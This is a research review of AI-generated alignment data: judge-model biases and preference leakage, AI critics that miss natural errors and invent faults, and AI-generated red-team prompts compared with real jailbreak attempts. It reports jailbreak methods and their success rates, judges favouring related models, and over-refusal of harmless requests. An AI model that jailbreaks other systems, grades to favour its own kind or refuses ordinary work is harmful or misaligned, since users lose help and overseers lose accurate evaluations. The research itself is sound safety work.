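In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two human-labeled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had released only combined labels. They found real disagreement among annotators, who preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases with only slight preferences.

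Few of these splits looked like careless mistakes. The researchers sorted a sample of them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the splits in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Other common causes were formatting and vague prompts, where both responses were based on reasonable interpretations. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the splits in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

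Zhang and colleagues then asked a judge model to compare the responses, with ties allowed, and counted how often it named a winner.

| How people voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was less decisive on ties, but about as decisive on strongly disputed pairs as on agreed ones. This makes sense if equally good responses look similar, while disagreement depends on who is reading them.

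Reward models trained on human labels had the same problem. Using the size of the reward gap to find disputed pairs gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label didn't help. A reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average raised the AUROC on MultiPref to 0.62 and was no worse at predicting which response people prefer. So human votes contain information about disagreement that standard training discards. If a judge gives one verdict per pair, its labels may not contain that information.

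AI judges can do better when they are allowed to express doubt. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer that they were uncertain. Every model gave that answer least often when all three annotators agreed, more often when two agreed, and most often when all three differed. Disputes in legal philosophy may be easier to spot than disputes about chatbot replies, but the result suggests that forcing a choice discards some of the information a judge could provide.

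### Whose preferences lose

Most things people want from AI are wanted by only a minority. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed open-ended answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. The 49% who did meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be.

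A biased judge could do the most harm on safety limits. In MultiPref pairs where people disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, Zhang and colleagues' judge chose compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. They also searched for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge model. They found 21 cases where one response complied and another refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response in all of them. In six cases, one model asked the user to clarify a vague request, and that model lost in five.

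In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that AI labels made the model safer than human labels did. But those labels compared the safety of responses, while the judges here compared overall quality. The instructions given to the AI may therefore determine which side's preferences are lost when people disagree.

A judge model's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested three judge models on MultiPref, which has labels from both crowd workers and experts. All three agreed more with the crowd workers' majority than with the experts', by about 5 to 7 points. A developer who checks a judge only against crowd workers could miss that it neglects what experts notice.

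### Judges compared with a single person

Another test for the loss of rare cases is whether AI judges do worse on responses that people disagree about. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor. Scores from AI judges and reward models tracked the average human rating less closely on responses where the raters disagreed.

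This doesn't prove that judges are bad at disputed cases, because responses people disagree about are harder for anyone to rank. Their average ratings often fall near the middle and so differ less. To know whether the judges did badly, we would need to see how well one person's ratings track the average of everyone else's.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, provide such a baseline for texts about software. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They compared each judge with the median human rating, and each person with the median of the others. These are the results for ratings of how well 569 short summaries covered what a piece of Python code does.

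| Rater | All summaries | People unanimous | All three people differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

People's agreement on the disputed summaries has to be low, because the summaries are in that group only if people disagreed about them. This makes the judges appear to beat people in the last column. He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place and using only the other two people's ratings to decide which summaries were disputed. That person's apparent lead was 0.39, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same test, so the judge was no better than an ordinary human rater.

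The 1.00 for unanimous summaries is also true by definition, so the first column is the fairest comparison. All four judges score below a person there, and the three newer ones score below GPT-4-turbo. No newer judge beat GPT-4-turbo in more than four of the study's nine comparisons. The judges also disagree with people on cases where all three people agreed, so their errors aren't limited to matters of taste.

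### When every response is similar

A judge can only choose between the responses it is given. If those responses are all alike, a minority preference can be lost before any labeling happens.

Jiang and colleagues found that different models' responses to the same open-ended request were 71% to 82% similar on average, measured with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

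Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that model responses were less alike than the original study suggested. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity threshold that the original study used as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's own answers would be.

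In 750 new responses from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 80.5%, along with many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. If a developer collects preferences by showing readers two of these responses at random, there is a 65% chance that both contain a river and only a 4% chance that neither does. A reader who is tired of the river metaphor will therefore rarely get to choose between two responses without it. A developer could look for the rarer ideas, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made responses more varied.

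### Biases toward position, length and effort

Judge models have several known biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured two of them and found that stronger judges were less biased, though none was free of bias. Swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% from stronger MiniMax models. A score for how much harmless padding swayed the judge was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

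These two biases should affect training differently. If a developer shows the responses in random order, a preference for the first one is unrelated to the response's content, so it adds noise that pulls the odds toward 50–50 and shrinks the learned reward gap. Lee and colleagues went further and averaged the verdicts from both orders. But a preference for padding always favors the longer response, so random order doesn't remove it and the model can learn from it.

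Judges may also exaggerate preferences that people share. *DSArena* (2026) compared people with three judge models on 500 pairs of data analyses by AI agents. People chose the analysis with more tool calls (uses of outside programs) 60.6% of the time, and the judges chose it 67.9% of the time. The log odds are 0.43 for people and 0.75 for the judges, a milder version of the 70–30 example. Careless human votes could explain some of the difference, since they also pull the odds toward 50–50.

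People can recognize a quality without wanting more of it. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and nearly all of 21 models agreed that one response was warmer and the other more direct. The models preferred the warmer, wordier response by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the direct one by 4 to 3. Seven votes are too few to establish a pattern, and the source dataset had truncated the longer response. But the example shows how a model judge can describe two responses correctly and still prefer a different one than people do.

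Adding more judges helps less if they share the same biases. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that three judges all disagreed with a user's vote in 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. Shared bias may not explain all of the gap, because users also disagree with each other. If users split 70–30 and every judge sides with the majority, all three will disagree with 30% of the votes without making a mistake. When the study averaged over many votes to compare whole systems, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

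*LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot replies, gives clearer evidence that adding more AI judges isn't enough by itself. When eight judges could choose either response or a tie, their majority vote matched the human choice only about half the time. A single small model trained on human preferences did better. Mixing in a few human labels doesn't generally cancel a judge's bias either, so Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it.

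### Do these biases reach the trained model?

There is strong evidence that AI-generated responses misrepresent what people want, but only weak evidence that AI-generated preference labels do. There seems to be no published experiment that measures an AI judge's length bias, trains a model on that judge's labels, and checks whether the model becomes wordier than one trained on human labels. In Lee and colleagues' study, the models trained on AI labels and on human labels both wrote longer responses than the starting model, and both still beat it after the researchers adjusted for length.

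A model trained on another model's responses clearly picks up that model's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. A small classifier correctly identified a copy's teacher 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This fits Blank and colleagues' result on caving to users, which also came from the models that wrote the responses.

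A label probably transmits less because the judge only chooses between existing responses. It can reward its own phrasing only where one response has more of it than the other.

### Judges that favor their own students

Li and colleagues used these copies to test whether a judge rates its own students too highly. They took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, had each of the three teachers write responses, and trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's responses. They then had the teachers judge the students in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

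Their score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its win rate when the other student's teacher is. Suppose the GPT-4o student beats the Gemini student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the leakage is 20%. The researchers calculate this for both students and take the mean. A score of zero means that each student does equally well with either judge.

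| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% means roughly that each judge gives its own student a 62% win rate where the other judge would give that student 38%, so the winner can depend on which judge is used.

The score only measures differences between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences, they could both overrate both students and still get a score of zero, so the near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that the two models are fair.

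Leakage also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral models trained on outputs from either GPT-4o or Gemini.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
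| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

The steady decline supports the idea that judges reward familiar habits. The last figure is less certain evidence because those judges were also older and weaker, and a less consistent judge would show less favoritism of any kind. The judges didn't seem to recognize their students, doing no better than chance when asked to identify them. But when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had nearly the same effect.

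The main experiment has no human votes, so it can't show which judge was closer to human preferences. A smaller test can, because Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs that people had already labeled. In each pair, one response came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly favored its student's response more often than it wrongly favored the other response, by 17.8 percentage points.

Leakage was much lower with preference labels. The researchers first trained Mistral on human-written examples, then had the teachers label pairs of responses and trained it on those labels with DPO. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students copied the teachers' responses. Even the 5.2% may not be a real effect. Showing a model four examples without training it gave −2.7%, which suggests that scores of a few points can arise by chance.

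Li and colleagues varied the relation directly, so their study gives stronger evidence than van Breugel and colleagues' ranking of models that tests favor models related to the generator. Using real test data isn't enough to prevent this. The test prompts came from established benchmarks, but the favoritism remained because a related model did the scoring, so developers need real judgments as well.

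### Human labels have similar faults

Human preference labels also contain errors. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 ways to remove or correct unreliable labels. The most consistent method deleted pairs when at least four of six reward models scored the rejected response higher. On HelpSteer2, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.51 to 6.83, while deleting pairs based on GPT-4o's disagreement alone lowered it to 5.66.

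These scores could be too high, as in preference leakage, because they came from another reward model, which may favor the same responses as the committee. Deleting a label because most reward models disagree with it may also delete a minority view. Publishers of human data sometimes do something similar. According to Zhang and colleagues, the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

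Preference training can narrow a model even when no AI generates the training data. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained with more weight on popular answers were worse at predicting how other people would write than models trained with equal weight on all answers. The same happened when the researchers reversed the weights or shuffled them at random. Much of the loss therefore comes from favoring some answers over others, regardless of who chooses which to favor.

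### What carries over

AI-generated preference labels lose minority views, as synthetic records lose rare patients, but mainly for different reasons. When people disagree about which response is better, an AI judge records a clear win for one, and preference training then amplifies that preference. Standard training on human votes also loses minority views, so it is uncertain how much AI labels add to the loss. To measure this, developers could train two models on the same response pairs, one with many human votes per pair and the other with an AI judge's verdicts, then have people with minority preferences compare the models. If a model also served as its own judge, developers would need to repeat the comparison after each round of training.

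When models write the responses, researchers have found that artifacts carry over into the models trained on them. Model judges clearly have length and style biases, but it is still mostly a prediction that their labels alone pass these biases on. Randomizing the order of the responses should correct for position bias.

Of the failures seen in privacy-driven synthetic data, overstated test results carry over most clearly to alignment training. A judge model related to the model that wrote the training responses can reverse the result of a comparison, even when the prompts come from an outside source. The equal win rates in Lee and colleagues' study are more trustworthy because people did the judging, though readers can learn little from them about which people were satisfied.

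## Do AI-written critiques catch the errors that models make in practice?

AI critics find many real errors, and in one large test on code, people usually preferred their critiques to those of experienced programmers. But developers often train and test critics on errors that someone planted. Critics tend to do worse on the errors that models make on their own, and they also report faults that don't exist.

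### Two uses for a critique

Developers use critiques in two ways. They can have a model revise its response using a critique and then train the model on the revision, as in Constitutional AI. Or they can give the critique to a person or judge model grading the response, so that the grade used in training is more accurate.

A false critique does more direct damage when a model uses it to revise its response than when a person uses it to grade one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a mathematics problem whose answer is 17. One model answered correctly, a second model objected that the reasoning was flawed, and the first then changed its answer to 7. Training on that revision would teach the error. A person who is grading can reject a false critique, but only if they recognize that it is false.

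Critiques may also add little to a revision. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique and revise the summaries. Revisions based on a critique were better than revisions without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Revising a summary eight times without a critique and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well.

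### Planting errors in good answers

People can write critiques of real responses for a model to imitate, but it is hard to know whether they found every error. Many responses also contain no serious error, so they teach a critic little. Planting an error in a response solves both problems, because whoever planted it knows what a good critique should mention.

Suppose a reply says that taking warfarin and ibuprofen together raises the risk of serious bleeding. To make a training example for a critic, someone changes "raises" to "lowers" and writes a critique pointing out the mistake. A critic trained on many such examples should learn to catch reversed facts. But a model might naturally make a different mistake, such as never asking which other medicines the user takes, and the critic gets no practice at finding omissions if nobody plants them.

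Synthetic patient records can have the same weakness. If a generator gives every heart attack patient chest pain, a model trained on its records may miss a heart attack in a real patient who has only nausea and fatigue. The generator leaves out unusual symptoms because they are rare in the data, while a person planting errors leaves out those they don't think of.

Planted errors can also differ from models' own errors in how often each type occurs. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes 20,000 planted reasoning errors, with the mix evened out so that the most common types wouldn't dominate. A critic trained on them sees more examples of rare types but can't learn from them how common each type is in practice.

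Difficulty is harder to predict. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared software bugs from several sources and measured how many Claude Sonnet 4 could fix.

| Source of the bugs | Average number of files changed | Share that Claude Sonnet 4 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Real projects | 1.2 | 70.8% |
| Automated changes to working code | 1.2 | 65.9% |
| An AI agent told to plant a bug | 1.3 | 54.6% |
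| An AI agent that broke something while adding a feature | 4.2 | 41.4% |

The automated bugs are about as hard to fix as the real ones, most of which people made. The bugs that an AI agent caused by accident are much harder to fix, and they most closely resemble the errors a critic of AI output has to find. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with the accidental bugs, though the older GPT-4o fixed more of those than of the ones an agent planted. The study measured fixing bugs, which is a different skill from critiquing.

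### A critic tested on both kinds of error

In the clearest early test, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

To train CriticGPT, researchers paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model and then CriticGPT itself. Most of the training data came from planted bugs.

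The researchers tested critics on new planted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a person had already caught. Contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. They preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 62.8% of the time on natural bugs.

This drop doesn't prove that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs. A person had already caught each natural bug, so these bugs were easier for people to spot and the human critiques were better too. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot, probably too hard, unlike synthetic patients, which are often too typical.

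Comparing two AI critics gives better evidence. The basic version of CriticGPT had a larger advantage over ordinary ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs, which is an example of rare-case loss. Generating longer critiques and keeping the highest-scoring ones recovered some of the lost coverage.

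Planting bugs still helped, because critics trained without them did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This was probably because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. CriticGPT, which was trained with planted bugs, also did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented problems than ChatGPT's but many more than people's, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high." Critics that reported more invented bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list is more likely to include the right one. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented problems than the originals and more real ones than critiques people wrote alone.

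In one of two further experiments on harder natural errors, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from which answers CriticGPT flagged, and some from critiques that misled reviewers.

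In the other experiment, contractors had to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. An early critic did not help them significantly. So a critic that helps people find errors they could have found with care can still fail to help with errors that everyone finds hard to spot.

### Spotting a flaw and stating it

A model may detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries, then choosing between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. For the second, the model critiqued both summaries and people were asked how serious the valid criticisms were.

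Choosing summaries by the model's estimates gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The same was true of logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. A gap can arise because the model detects a mistake but leaves it out of its critique, or because its estimate reflects something more general, such as a careless style of writing, and not any particular mistake.

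McAleese and colleagues found that AI-written critiques can catch bugs that a classifier misses. They trained classifiers to detect whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Developers could therefore use both a score and a critique, since each can catch errors that the other misses.

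As with the sampling cutoffs that keep rare diagnoses out of synthetic records, checking only the output underestimates what the model has learned.

Even incomplete critiques can help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked writers to hide a flaw in a summary and had other people look for it. The searchers found it 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without. These flaws were planted too, so the result doesn't show how many natural flaws people would still miss with critiques.

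### Has the gap closed since 2024?

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on planted and natural bugs with a current critic, so we can't quantify how much the gap has narrowed. More recent experiments suggest that the gap remains a problem when models learn only by imitating corrections of planted errors.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to correct their own mistakes in multiplication problems and simple Sudoku puzzles. They inserted a wrong step into a correct solution, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. To test a model, they stopped a solution just after an error and checked whether the model detected the error.

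On multiplication, the model Gemma detected 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The planted errors included every important type of natural error. When the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, they found an exact match for 99 of them.

The difference probably comes from where the errors occur. A program can put a wrong digit at a step the model usually gets right, where it stands out, while a natural error occurs where the model itself gives the wrong digit a high probability. Another model, Qwen, detected 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the mistake.

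This problem may be smaller for a separate critic, which won't necessarily rate the same wrong steps as plausible. The tasks were also very simple. Planted errors have worked better with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), training with planted errors raised accuracy after an earlier mistake in the conversation by 43%, relative to the same training without them.

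Other researchers train critics on the mistakes that models actually make. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding a critic only for improving the revised answer makes it too cautious or too aggressive, so the paper first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a reward that counts both the wrong answers a critique corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. For one small model, this raised average accuracy after critique from 38% to 51%, while four other training methods reached at most 42%. Both methods rely on knowing the right answer.

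Current models overlook many real errors. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to find bugs in 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025. The best model found 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

Most of the other bugs that the models reported were real, but of different types. Faulty arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up only 8% of the models' findings but 18% of the fixes. All ten models reported a similar mix of bug types, so combining critics from several companies may not catch the bugs that each one misses. However, humans wrote most of the bugs in these projects, and reviewing a whole project is harder than critiquing one response.

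### Faults that don't exist

Asking for a critique can make a model more likely to reject a correct answer. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models to judge correct solutions to programming problems without running the code. In one collection, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. The same change raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate from 26% to 36%.

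With the longer instructions, GPT-4o also stopped accepting faulty solutions, but it had accepted only 2% of them before. In nearly half of their explanations for rejecting correct code, the models made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without an example. In another 14%, they invented a requirement that wasn't in the task.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Let p be the share of responses with an error, c the share of those errors that the critic catches, and f the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are real is

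p · c / [p · c + (1 − p) · f]

Suppose a critic flags 90% of responses that contain errors and 10% of those that don't. In a test where half the responses contain planted errors, 90% of its alarms are real. If only one response in 100 has an error in practice, about 8% of its alarms are real. The critic's error rates are the same in both cases, but people who use it in practice will see mostly false alarms.

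According to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), detectors trained on planted bugs scored over 90% in tests, but fewer than 10% of their alarms in real projects were correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), about AI judges in an educational product, reports that once real failures become rare, false alarms can outnumber them even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### When a critique can be checked

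A critique is easier to check than a synthetic patient because it describes a response that the reader can inspect, while the patient corresponds to no real person. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, a developer can run it on one. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that all agreed that a widely used encryption library had a security flaw. A single test on the software showed that the flaw didn't exist.

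Such checks also work at scale. Paina and colleagues had AI judges try to demonstrate each reported bug by running code. The judges confirmed 84% of the sampled reports that didn't match a maintainer's fix, and a human grader agreed with 93% of their clear verdicts. In mathematics, a known answer or a formal proof can serve as the check.

Checking a critique can expose problems the critic invented, but not problems it missed. In *RPCBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 noticed 60% of the false assumptions in requests for recommendations, which leaves no critique to check for the other 40%. Finding missed errors requires an independent list of errors, such as the maintainers' fixes, just as finding diagnoses missing from synthetic records requires the real records.

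Experts can only partly check long advice. A pharmacist can confirm that a reply overlooked a blood thinner, but not that it should have been more cautious about a vague symptom. Critiques of scientific papers are similarly hard to check. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), researchers examined 100 AI criticisms that matched nothing on a reference list of limitations. They judged 13% wrong and 67% valid or plausibly valid, but they were assessing their own system.

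People may not agree on whether an ethical critique such as "this reply is too judgmental" is right. Saunders and colleagues warn that critiques may not suit tasks where people's preferences differ. A judge model can still check whether the critique describes the reply accurately, but its verdict on whether the tone is wrong has the same biases as AI preference labels.

### Which failures carry over

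Two failures of privacy-driven synthetic data also appear in AI-written critiques, and neither depends on privacy noise. The clearer one is that tests overstate performance. A critic can do well on planted errors and badly on natural ones, because the same process produced its training data and its test. The other is the loss of rare cases, which appears in code, where CriticGPT learned to ignore types of error that were uncommon in its training data.

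Invented criticisms are common artifacts, and the change from 17 to 7 shows how one can enter the training data. No one has measured how often this happens in large alignment datasets, or whether the models trained on them become less accurate or more cautious. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the best test would compare models trained with and without critiques, but they considered it too expensive.

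The evidence on drift is only suggestive. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's later code reviewer found fewer of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. Code authors acted on 46% of its comments on AI-written changes, compared with 53% for human-written ones. These figures compare two kinds of code at one time, whereas measuring drift would require testing the same critic on the natural errors of each new model. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have compared critics' performance on planted and natural errors in ethical or long-form advice, where developers have the fewest other ways to check a critic.

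## Do AI-generated red-team prompts cover what real users and attackers do?

AI-generated red-team prompts can cover dangers that rarely come up in real conversations, but they are a poor guide to how often those dangers occur. Training on them makes models much safer, even against attacks written by people, but tests from the same generator exaggerate the improvement. A model trained only on generated attacks may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

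### How models write red-team prompts

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to provoke harmful behavior in another at scale, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a start-up's report on a safety filter. In a typical setup today, a model writes prompts on a given topic, the target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer is harmful. Developers use the prompts to test models, train them to refuse, or train a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

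A generator rewarded only for success gains nothing extra by finding a second weakness. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested this with 159 harmful requests, counting two successful prompts as different only if their meanings were far enough apart. Against Vicuna, a small model, the automated method AutoDAN succeeded on 89% of the requests but never found a second, different prompt. PAIR, another method, succeeded on 94%, and WildTeaming's own method on 93%. But when the researchers averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different prompts within 30 attempts, PAIR scored 60% and WildTeaming 88%. The usual success rate can therefore hide a lack of variety, much as overall accuracy can hide missing diagnoses.

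Developers can also require variety from the start. HaloGuard's developers divided safe and unsafe requests into 2,940 subcategories and generated prompts for each. This ensures that every listed topic appears, but the prompts may still miss topics that nobody thought to list. *AutoRed* (2025) generates prompts without a starting list of harmful requests and reports that they are more varied than those from earlier methods.

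### Generated and real prompts compared

WildTeaming also searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for harmful prompts that had worked on a lightly safety-trained model. Nobody had asked these users to attack anything. GPT-4 then listed the techniques in each of these prompts and in prompts from other sources.

| Source | Prompts | Different techniques | Techniques per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
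| Real users | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Three automated methods | About 400 each | 118 to 162 each | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Three public safety-training datasets | 500 each | 66 to 84 each | 1.8 to 2.1 |

Real users' prompts contain 35 to 48 times as many different techniques as those from each automated method, but there are also about 42 times as many real prompts. A fair comparison would use a random sample of 400 real prompts. New techniques become harder to find as a collection grows, so that sample would probably contain well over 135 techniques, which is 1/42 of the total. Real attacks are therefore probably more varied than generated ones, but the table can't show by how much.

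Real users' prompts also used more techniques per prompt, a measure that doesn't depend on sample size. Some of that difference may exist because the user data included only prompts that had worked, which probably removed many simple attempts. Prompts written by people aren't necessarily varied, either. One of the safety-training datasets consists of attacks by crowdworkers, and it had the fewest techniques per prompt.

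Wording may matter less than content. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared 184 harmful 4chan posts with versions rewritten by a model, and found no significant difference in how models responded. But each rewrite kept the content of a real post, so the study can't show whether a model would have generated that content without the post.

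Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries. Prompts within the attack sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. Most users aren't attackers, so this difference is expected, and the attack sets could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. WildTeaming's 16,854 prompts come close, but many are from people who had agreed to have their chats published, which a serious attacker probably wouldn't do.

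### Steering a generator toward rare cases

A generator of synthetic hospital records tends to leave out rare diagnoses because it learns mostly from common ones, but a developer of red-team prompts can ask for rare cases. If one conversation in 100,000 is about a certain poison, a sample of real conversations may contain none, while a generator can write a thousand prompts about it on request.

Such steering can fill gaps in training data. *Baszta* (2026) added 340 generated prompts about crime, written in the style of expected prompts, to the training data for a Polish safety classifier. The classifier's score for detecting crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985 out of 1, though the two versions compared may differ in other ways. In a more controlled test, leaving out only the generated crime prompts lowered the average score across all categories by 4.6 points, while leaving out all generated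 data lowered it by 16.2.

Steering can also make tests harder. In *NodeSyn* (2026), steered questions about self-harm led to more responses that safety classifiers flagged than human-written questions or ordinary generated ones did. But prompts that provoke more failures aren't necessarily prompts that people send. If wᵢ is the share of real conversations in category i, and fᵢ is how often the model fails in that category, the overall failure rate is

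F = w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + w₃ · f₃ + …

A generated test can estimate how often a model fails on each kind of prompt, but not how common each kind is in real use. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts about a certain poison and on no others. If those prompts make up half of the test but only one in 100,000 real prompts, the model's failure rate is 5% on the test and one in a million in real use. Even the 10% is right only if the generated prompts about the poison resemble the ones people write.

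Selecting hard prompts causes the same problem when the prompts are real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast whether different kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. Forecasts based on real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved got the direction right in 7 of the 13 cases where the rate changed substantially, about as good as a coin toss. Forecasts based on a random sample of real conversations got it right in 12.

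Generated scenarios may still be good enough to rank models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in real public chats. The ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses generated conversations to look for serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts. If so, the agreement is only weak evidence that Petri's scenarios match the rare dangers that occur in real use.

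A thousand generated prompts are also not a thousand independent tests, because many are variations on one idea. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

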